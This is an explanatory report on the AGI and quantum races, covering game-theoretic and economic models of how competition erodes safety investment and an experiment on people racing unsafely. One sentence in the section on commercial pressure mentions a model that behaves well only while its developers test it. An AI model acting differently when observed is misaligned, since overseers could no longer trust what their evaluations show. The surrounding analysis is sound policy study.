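# The races for artificial general intelligence and quantum computing, and whether nuclear agreements offer a model

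## What is being raced for, and what the nuclear comparison claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of very small systems, such as single atoms or electrons. A large one could break much of the encryption that now protects financial, diplomatic and military messages. Companies and governments, especially in the United States and China, are competing to build both. Many people close to the AI race fear that it leaves developers too little time to make their systems safe. Some of them look to the nuclear agreements of the Cold War for a remedy, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

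### AGI and the value of being first

There is no agreed definition of AGI, so it is unclear what would count as winning the race to build it. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, traces one early definition to a 1997 conference paper on international security. In that paper, Mark Gubrud described systems usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, chose an economic test in its 2018 charter, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and one business definition sets the threshold at $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gives AI systems the test batteries that psychologists use on people and reports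 a percentage, where 100 represents the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and argues that speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a better measure. Competitors who disagree about the definition cannot tell whether they have lost, and a treaty restricting AGI would need a test that all sides accept.

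Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. American officials now also use the word for AI in general. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, President Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence (SI)" and rejected "globalist regulation" of it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

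The case for being first is partly military. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) sets out the debate in papers for RAND, an American research organisation, and the University of Pennsylvania. In his chapter, Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes that a state might fear a rival's AI could lead to the loss of its nuclear deterrent, a cyber offensive it cannot stop, or a massive gap in economic growth. Being first could also matter because AI may come to do AI research. METR lists this as something that could speed up the arrival of AGI. It could also turn a small lead into a large one, since the leading developer would have the best AI for improving its own systems.

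Other specialists doubt that reaching AGI first would bring so large an advantage. Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could respond with decoys, dispersal and other means of delivery. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone so close together that none would have time to remake the international order. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops, which implies that arriving first would not settle which of them ends up stronger. Participants in a policy exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* did not resolve whether AGI would give its first owner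 a durable advantage, but they wanted the US government to be able to judge this quickly.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

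### Quantum computers and encryption

An ordinary computer works with bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 (a superposition) until they are measured. Measurement returns a single result, so a quantum computer is no faster at most tasks. It is faster only on problems whose mathematics lets the wrong answers cancel out and the right one stand out. Factoring very large numbers is one such problem. RSA, one of the most widely used kinds of public-key encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can factor such numbers in a reasonable time.

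Qubits are also fragile. Slight disturbances from their surroundings cause errors, which engineers counter by spreading the information over several qubits so that the machine can detect and repair faults (Krelina 2025, *An Introduction to Military Quantum Technology for Policymakers*). Engineers combine many error-prone hardware units, called physical qubits, into one protected unit, called a logical qubit. A code-breaking machine would need many of both, and estimates of how many keep changing.

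Krelina lists other military uses, including logistics, new materials and simulations for stealth design. Breaking encryption stands out because the winner would gain suddenly, with widespread losses for everyone else. But the losers could respond without anyone's consent by moving to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and which its designers expect to resist quantum attack. Messages that an adversary recorded before the change would remain exposed. It is hard to name a comparable remedy against another country's AGI.

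### Companies, states and the argument from China

The contestants in AI are mainly companies. The American frontier developers, which train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On the Chinese side, 80,000 Hours names the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. These companies do not all have the same goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers, short of some inputs and guided by Beijing's priorities, as racing along other lines of progress. In quantum computing, Google, IBM, Amazon and Alibaba compete with many smaller firms. The US National Quantum Initiative, a large Chinese programme and the European Union's Quantum Flagship support the field.

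Companies and governments push each other to move faster. Even Anthropic, which wants restraint, cites competition with China. Amodei wants to slow the improvement of AI models but holds that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and Anthropic counts the prospect of Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome. Politicians are blunter. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and his former AI adviser David Sacks has said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts".

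Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, calls this family of arguments "but China". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because if no lead is ever enough, the time for restraint never comes. The facts about the lead are also disputed. An academic interviewed for Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) called it "narrow and fragile". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six or seven months. It adds that Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and would be 13 or 14 months behind without them, so a slowdown in America would slow China too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at about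 sixteen to one. These two figures differ too much for either to count as a measurement, but both suggest that the US has more room to slow down than "every month counts" implies.

Governments need the firms. Brundage expects public agencies to get their most advanced AI mainly from private developers. In RAND's exercise, a US company asked for government support, and participants often favoured capital investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. A state that relies on a company for part of its defence has a reason not to hold that company back.

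### Why rivals who would both prefer caution may still rush

The security dilemma is the oldest explanation. A country that moves troops to its border because it fears an invasion looks to its neighbour as if it is about to invade, so the neighbour arms in response. Kreps, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that this happens because states assume the worst when they cannot tell defence from attack. She thinks AI makes the problem harder than missiles did, because progress lies in code, data and private computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily count. Even an offer of restraint can look hostile. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports the view of Chinese experts that American calls to slow AI and American calls to press on both aim to contain China. The article relays the Global Times, a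 Chinese state newspaper, so it is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately think.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects are questioned separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and both fare worse than if they had kept silent. In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. The usual example is Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

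One table can show both games. Suppose that developers A and B each either work carefully, testing for longer and releasing later, or rush. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better. T is the payoff for rushing while the rival is careful.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **A rushes** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

With T at 4 this is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by rushing if B is careful (4 against 3) and also if B rushes (1 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1, when both could have had 3 by being careful. Better information does not help, because rushing is worth exactly 1 more to A whatever A believes about B. If A believes that B will be careful with probability q, care is worth 3q to A and rushing is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1. Enforcement does help, because a penalty larger than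 1 for rushing makes care the better choice whatever the other side does. But somebody has to be able to detect the rushing and impose the penalty.

When T is 2, the game is an assurance game. A now prefers care if B is careful (3 against 2), but still prefers to rush if B rushes. Care is worth 3q, as before, and rushing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so A does better with care if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. A needs no penalty, only credible information about B. How credible that information must be depends on how much A loses by being careful when B rushes. If being the only careful party brings −3 instead of 0, A must be more than 80 per cent sure that B will be careful.

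Much of the disagreement about AI is over the size of T. T is higher if the first mover's advantage lasts, and lower if a rushed system is likely to harm its own builder. Both games appear in the papers of Kreps and colleagues. Kreps sees a prisoner's dilemma in openness between states, since a country that discloses its progress while its rival conceals may end up worse off. Brundage imagines companies or countries that want to follow common safety rules and worry only that the others will cheat. This is an assurance game, though he doesn't call it one. He also points out that neither Washington nor Beijing gains if the other loses control of its AI.

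The drawbacks of an agreement depend on the kind of race. In an arms race, rivals build up weapons against each other, and two countries that each add a hundred missiles end up poorer and no safer. In a race to innovate, the prize goes to whoever is first with something new, and outsiders often benefit. Two firms competing for a vaccine may duplicate work and skimp on trials, but patients may get the vaccine sooner. AI has features of both kinds of race, and CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) compares it with both the nuclear arms race and the space race. A limit on missiles takes away little that ordinary people wanted, whereas a limit on AI could delay medicines. Amodei feels the harm of such delays personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

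### Two claims to test

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that competition lowers safety investment, meaning the time, money, computing power or speed that a developer gives up to reduce the chance of harm. The second is that nuclear-era agreements show how to stop this. Competition could badly damage safety even if nothing from the nuclear age applied to AI. Nuclear treaties mostly limited weapons and materials, so a treaty could achieve its aims without showing how to make a developer more careful.

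The claim about safety investment has wide support among people who work on AI. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes racing as a risk amplifier, which makes other dangers worse because developers release systems before testing them adequately. But competition could also improve safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and customers who want reliable products might reward that. Mathematical models can show which assumptions lead to which result, and experiments can show whether people in a simplified race behave as the models predict. The conduct of real firms is the most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest to interpret because nobody can observe the same firm without its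 rivals. For example, Brundage reports that outside testing before a release now takes days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months, but he grants that more practised safety teams may explain part of the change.

The evidence on the claim about nuclear agreements is historical and technical. It covers what the treaties limited, what states would have built without them, what inspectors found or missed, and whether an inspector in a data centre or a quantum laboratory could see anything comparable. Contributors to the RAND collection disagree on that last point. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and any inspection close enough to tell them apart would expose secrets. Brundage thinks IAEA-style verification might work, because frontier AI depends on specialised chips from a few suppliers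 and on computing clusters that are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of power.

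## What formal models say about racing and safety

Economists and AI researchers have used mathematical models to examine the claim that competition lowers safety investment. These models represent developers as players who have fixed aims and do whatever serves those aims best. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Modellers must state their assumptions, so when two models give different results on, for example, whether openness makes a race safer, a reader can find the assumption responsible.

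### A race decided by capability minus caution

Later authors often start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The enmity e is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

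Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by d. If the leader picks safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, for an expected payoff of about s − d. If the rival stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good when s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1.

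If the leader has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, it can maintain a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity is 1, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The leader cuts its precautions because the rival could overtake it, even though the rival never does in either case.

Armstrong and colleagues also compare how risk changes with what teams know about capability. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. A team that learns it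 is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Having no knowledge is always safest in the model, but private knowledge can be more dangerous than full knowledge. With e and µ both at 0.5, the risks are 50 per cent with no knowledge, 78 per cent with private knowledge and 67 per cent with full knowledge.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 per cent when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and from 42 to 67 per cent when they know every team's capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls from about 2 per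 cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to the stage before anyone knows who is ahead. Each of n teams then expects a payoff equal to the average safety level multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)(1 − e))/n. Since n and e are fixed, a team's expected payoff depends only on average safety, and every team would gain from a binding rule that all take full precautions. The teams have reason to agree on this rule early, because a team that already knows it is well behind can win only by cutting safety and might refuse.

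### How carelessness can spread

In Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, developers copy whichever behaviour has been earning more, rather than working out their best strategy. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race between two players over W rounds. In each round they share a market benefit in proportion to their speed, and whoever reaches the final target first takes a large prize, B. Some players always follow safety rules and others never do. A player who skips precautions may be found out and lose that round's benefit. If the winner never took precautions, a disaster follows with probability p.

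A simplified version of the model shows how this works. It ignores the market benefit and assumes that skipping safety makes a developer v times as fast and that the winner loses the prize if there is a disaster. Payoffs are per round, in units of B/W. Two careful players get 1/2 each. A careless player facing a careful one gets (1 − p)v, and the careful one gets nothing. Two careless players get (1 − p)v/2 each. In a population with equal numbers of both types, careless players average 3(1 − p)v/4 and careful players average 1/4, so carelessness spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3v). But a population of careless players does better than a population of careful ones only if p is below 1 − 1/v.

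If skipping safety makes development 50 per cent faster (v = 1.5), these thresholds are 78 and 33 per cent. Between the two thresholds, developers gradually come to skip safety, although all of them would earn more if all were careful. Above 78 per cent, skipping safety no longer gives them an advantage. Below 33 per cent, developers as a group profit from rushing and a safety rule would cost them money, though this calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. The model describes many developers imitating one another over a long time, so it fits a handful of AI companies only loosely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behaved in a simple race of this kind.

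### When shared ruin drops out of the decision

It seems natural that a large enough disaster would make everyone stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, because both players suffer the disaster whoever causes it. The first player to deploy AGI pays a cost I and obtains something worth V, of which the other player gets a share S. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intended. Otherwise both players lose D. The expected payoffs are:

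- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D. A player who considered only whether deployment was worth the risk would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region". In that region, players deploy at an expected loss because they think following would be worse.

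Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 10, π is 0.8, S is 0 and the harm from a disaster is 100. A player then deploys once AGI is worth 12.5, although deployment is worth the risk only once AGI is worth 37.5. Doubling the harm to 200 raises the second threshold to 62.5 but leaves the first at 12.5, because the size of the disaster cancels out of it. The probability of disaster still affects when players deploy. If π falls to 0.4, they wait until AGI is worth 25, because they are less likely to get a prize that only an aligned system delivers.

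The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys at once and just as dangerously, so waiting prevents nothing. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the follower's payoff would not include the disaster. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the race is already under way and that each side must take the other's acceleration as given, but this is a political judgment that can't be derived from the mathematics.

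The model may also understate the value of delay. Tan assumes that alignment becomes more likely with research time, but the thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so neither player weighs the safety that more research would bring. Tan places today's race inside the suicide region without estimating V, D or π. Tan cites the acceleration of 2024 and 2025 as consistent with the model, but it is equally consistent with developers having thought the warnings exaggerated.

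Tan's extension to players who trust themselves more than their rivals may describe AI companies better. If a player thinks its own AGI would be aligned with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, leading is worth an extra 0.1 × D to it. If D is 50, the minimum value of AGI at which the player deploys falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 100, the player deploys even if AGI is worth nothing to it. So the player that most fears catastrophe may hurry the most. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

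### Pacing when both firms can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may occur at any moment, at a rate economists call a hazard. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β.

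In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. If two evenly matched firms race forever, the present value of each firm's expected profits is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times its current profit. If both stay exactly at the safety threshold, their profits grow more slowly but they face no hazard, and the multiple is 1/(r − g(α − β)). Staying at the threshold is therefore worth more than racing when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

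Below that cutoff, firms cannot sustain restraint. Both do better for themselves by racing, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The only losses from a disaster that the model counts are destroyed profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to hold back.

Above a second cutoff, at (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing to the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows, because the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up. Racing by both firms is then no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, it is stable for both firms to race and also for both to hold back, as in an assurance game. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader who slows against a rival that never will gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for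 racing. Two level firms that both keep to the threshold get 0.4. Restraint would therefore pay well if both firms adopted it, but the leader won't slow alone because it would earn slightly less than by racing.

Companies can keep their best systems to themselves for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival sees it. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead during the delay and keeps it after the rival finds out and starts racing too. Restraint can remain stable with a longer delay when the hazard is higher. With the same profit figures, r = 3 and a constant hazard, their condition gives a longest delay of about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, where one unit of delay is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Above a hazard of 1, restraint is stable whatever the delay.

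When each firm takes too long to learn what its rival is doing, both race even though both would prefer restraint, so secrecy turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. This helps only when the hazard is in the middle range. When the hazard is low, a firm still prefers to race even if it sees everything its rival does.

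### More developers, and how much the prize matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Their main result is that when more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

A simple example, which is not their model, shows why. Suppose that each firm splits its budget between speed and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, its AI is safe with a probability equal to the share of its budget spent on safety, and it gains only by winning safely. In equilibrium, each of n equal firms spends (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed. If the same total budget is divided among five firms instead of two, that fraction rises from a third to four ninths. It rises because a smaller firm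 starts with a smaller chance of winning, so it has more to take from its rivals by shifting money to speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though they expect to lose. This resembles Tan's result but comes from the number of competitors. They find that consolidation, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous on arrival depends on which side of the critical size the market is. A tax on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another.

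Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the separate causes of haste. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable, while the share for safety stays at 5 per cent. Slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability.

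Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay by everyone would reduce the total hazard. A developer that slows down alone reduces it by only V/N. It also loses r, because its profits arrive a month later, and some of its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan sets that last loss at κ(N − 1)f/N, where κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates and f is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. A developer therefore accepts the delay only if

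V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)f.

Under a common rule that sets one pace for all, a delay is worth accepting whenever V ≥ r, because it lowers the hazard for everyone and leaves each developer's odds of winning unchanged. With three developers and Gan's figures, a month of delay is worth accepting under the common rule if it cuts the total hazard by at least 0.25 per cent, whereas a racing developer would require a cut of at least 8.3 per cent. The racing developer counts only a third of the hazard, an effect Gan calls the hazard externality, and this accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the difference. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points.

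| Gan's case with three developers | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing, but arrival dates do not affect the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing developers get through the period in 18 months, while under the common rule it takes 69. How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is due to the contest depends on the order in which the two causes are removed, because they multiply each other. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap, but if the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only the last 39 per cent. Averaging over both orders attributes 65 per cent of the gap to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, that average falls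 to 44 per cent.

These percentages are much weaker evidence than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing developers would spend exactly half their compute on research. The contest's share is whatever discounting and the hazard externality leave unexplained, so the exercise cannot show that real companies compete for the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the other two causes alone make developers spend more than half, so the contest explains nothing. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though those estimates are not based on such rapid development.

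The common rule in the table is also far more drastic than any rule a government is likely to impose. When Gan limits the delay in arrival to at most a year, the best rule still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Gan's comparisons of policies depend less on the exact figures. If one of three developers adopts the common rule's pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what it would be if the rule bound all three. Extra safety work also encourages developers to move faster. When every developer raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, each also raises its research share from 50 to 75 per cent. Risk falls to 54 per cent, whereas the same safety effort under a common rule would bring it to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects safety audits like those in the voluntary White House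 Accord of September 2026 to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

A similar problem could affect subsidies for safety research. Gan cites a 2023 model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager that covers such subsidies and the price of compute. In Gan's own model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if developers didn't change speed. But they respond by racing harder, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent, and about a quarter of the subsidy's benefit is lost.

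### Why the models disagree

More information about rivals makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but safer in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level once, so a team can use news about a rival only to judge how much it has to risk. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other's moves, and both stay slow because each knows that its rival would see it speed up and could do the same. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, governments that publish rankings of who is ahead, without any arrangement for responding to a breach, could encourage risk-taking without deterring anyone from speeding up.

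Tan expects both effects, at different times. Reliable monitoring calms a leader that learns its rival is years away. Near the end of the race, the side that is behind learns that it is about to lose and may hurriedly deploy an unsafe system. Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer's research adds to the danger of a frontier that all of them share, so all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan grants that, in practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and that what they publish reaches foreign rivals. People arguing about "transparency" often confuse knowing how far a rival has got with having the rival's technology.

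In most of the models, more rivals make the race more dangerous, but for different reasons. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more firms share a fixed pool of resources, while in Gan's each new developer brings its own compute. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same, going from two developers to three and then four raises the share of compute each devotes to research from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, research shares may fall, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated. Tan's cancellation holds for any number of players, so removing a few would not restore the deterrent. More teams help in one case, Armstrong and colleagues' race in which each team knows only its own strength. That case is hard to find in an industry where companies publish test scores for their models.

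The models differ most on whether higher risk stops a race. It does in Fudenberg and Koh's model and in the evolutionary model, but not in Tan's. Tan's players assume their rival will deploy anyway, so holding back saves nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down removes the danger for as long as it stays ahead. Gan's model adds the condition that delay must make AI safer. If safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down only lengthens the time that people live with dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow development. When Gan makes safety research a quarter less productive, risk rises and developers put more of their compute into racing, up to 95 per cent. A high estimate of the risk therefore does not guarantee restraint. Developers also have to believe that extra time would lower the risk and that their rivals would not use that time to overtake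 them.

The models alone cannot establish which of them fits the world, and nobody has measured the enmity between American and Chinese developers, the rate at which the hazard grows or the size of the prize. The models mostly treat a company or a state as a single decision-maker and safety as a single number, and they usually assume that everyone agrees about the danger. In reality, some developers think catastrophe is likely while others think the idea is absurd, and in any model the latter will not slow down to reduce the risk. The models do show that competition can lead careful, well-informed players to take risks that all of them would rather avoid.

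### When safety does not cost speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need some safety to be effective in the real world. A bank will not give an AI system access to its accounts if the system sometimes invents transactions, so work on reliability can win customers and pay for more research.

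To include this in the model, suppose that each unit of safety also earns a developer k in sales and investment, so that its score is c − (1 − k)s. A rival that is behind by d now has to cut its safety by d/(1 − k) to overtake, and the leader can keep its safety at d/(e(1 − k)), up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 when k is 0, 0.4 when k is 0.5, and 1 when k is 0.8. Once k exceeds 1, more safety raises a developer's score, so competition pushes every team towards complete safety.

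How far commercial pressure improves safety depends on what customers can see. They can notice when an assistant gives wrong answers and switch to another, but they cannot easily tell that a model would help someone make a weapon, or that it behaves well only while its developers are testing it. Customers also have little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Commercial pressure may therefore produce AI that is dependable in daily use but still dangerous in the rare cases that most of these formal models are about.

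Liability could address some of what customers miss. In Tan's model it works because only the player who deploys has to pay, so the payment affects the decision to deploy, while the shared disaster cancels out. With I at 10, π at 0.8 and D at 100, a liability of 200 raises the value at which a player deploys from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment becomes worthwhile when both players' losses count. Guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent of the prize would have the same effect, because coming second would be less bad. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a version of this sharing, called a windfall clause.

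Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that no court would be left to collect the money after one. Tan instead proposes that developers deposit a smaller sum before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Any such deposit raises the threshold somewhat, and it could approach the full cost of disasters that people would survive. In Tan's equation, however, the developer pays only if the AI turns out to be misaligned. Under the proposal, the developer would lose the deposit for any uncertified deployment, so the calculated amounts do not apply exactly. Liability also does not reduce the prize. Tan concedes that a developer expecting total dominance might accept losing the deposit, and therefore recommends combining liability with a shared prize.

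## What experiments with human players and language models show

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to race each other in a simple online game, rather than using a formal model to work out what a player with fixed aims would do. Each player ran an imaginary company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing what the other was choosing.

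### How the race worked

A Safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. An Unsafe choice also earned more points in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

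At the end of the race, the winner, or both players after a tie, faced a random draw that could wipe out everything they had earned in it. A player who finished behind faced no draw. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Domingos and Han varied only this maximum.

Take a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, in which A always chooses Unsafe and B always chooses Safe. A finishes on 13.5 steps and B on 9. A has 21.6 points from the rounds and 100 from the prize, but a 60 per cent chance of losing them, so A's expected earnings are 48.6 points. B keeps 5.4. The same arithmetic gives one player's expected points for every combination of players who never change their choice:

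| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe has the higher expected score whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does best by matching the rival, as in an assurance game. But players could change their choice from round to round, which made full caution hard to sustain. Against a rival who is always Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe eight times wins by half a step. If the maximum risk is 60 per cent, that player's risk is only 6.7 per cent, and the expected score is 103 points instead of 59.

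### What people did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes and a bonus of up to £5. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and a single round was worth between one and five pence.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no such difference. In the evolutionary model behind the experiment, by contrast, Unsafe play almost disappears at the highest risk. The researchers also could not predict players' choices from a gambling task that measured their appetite for risk.

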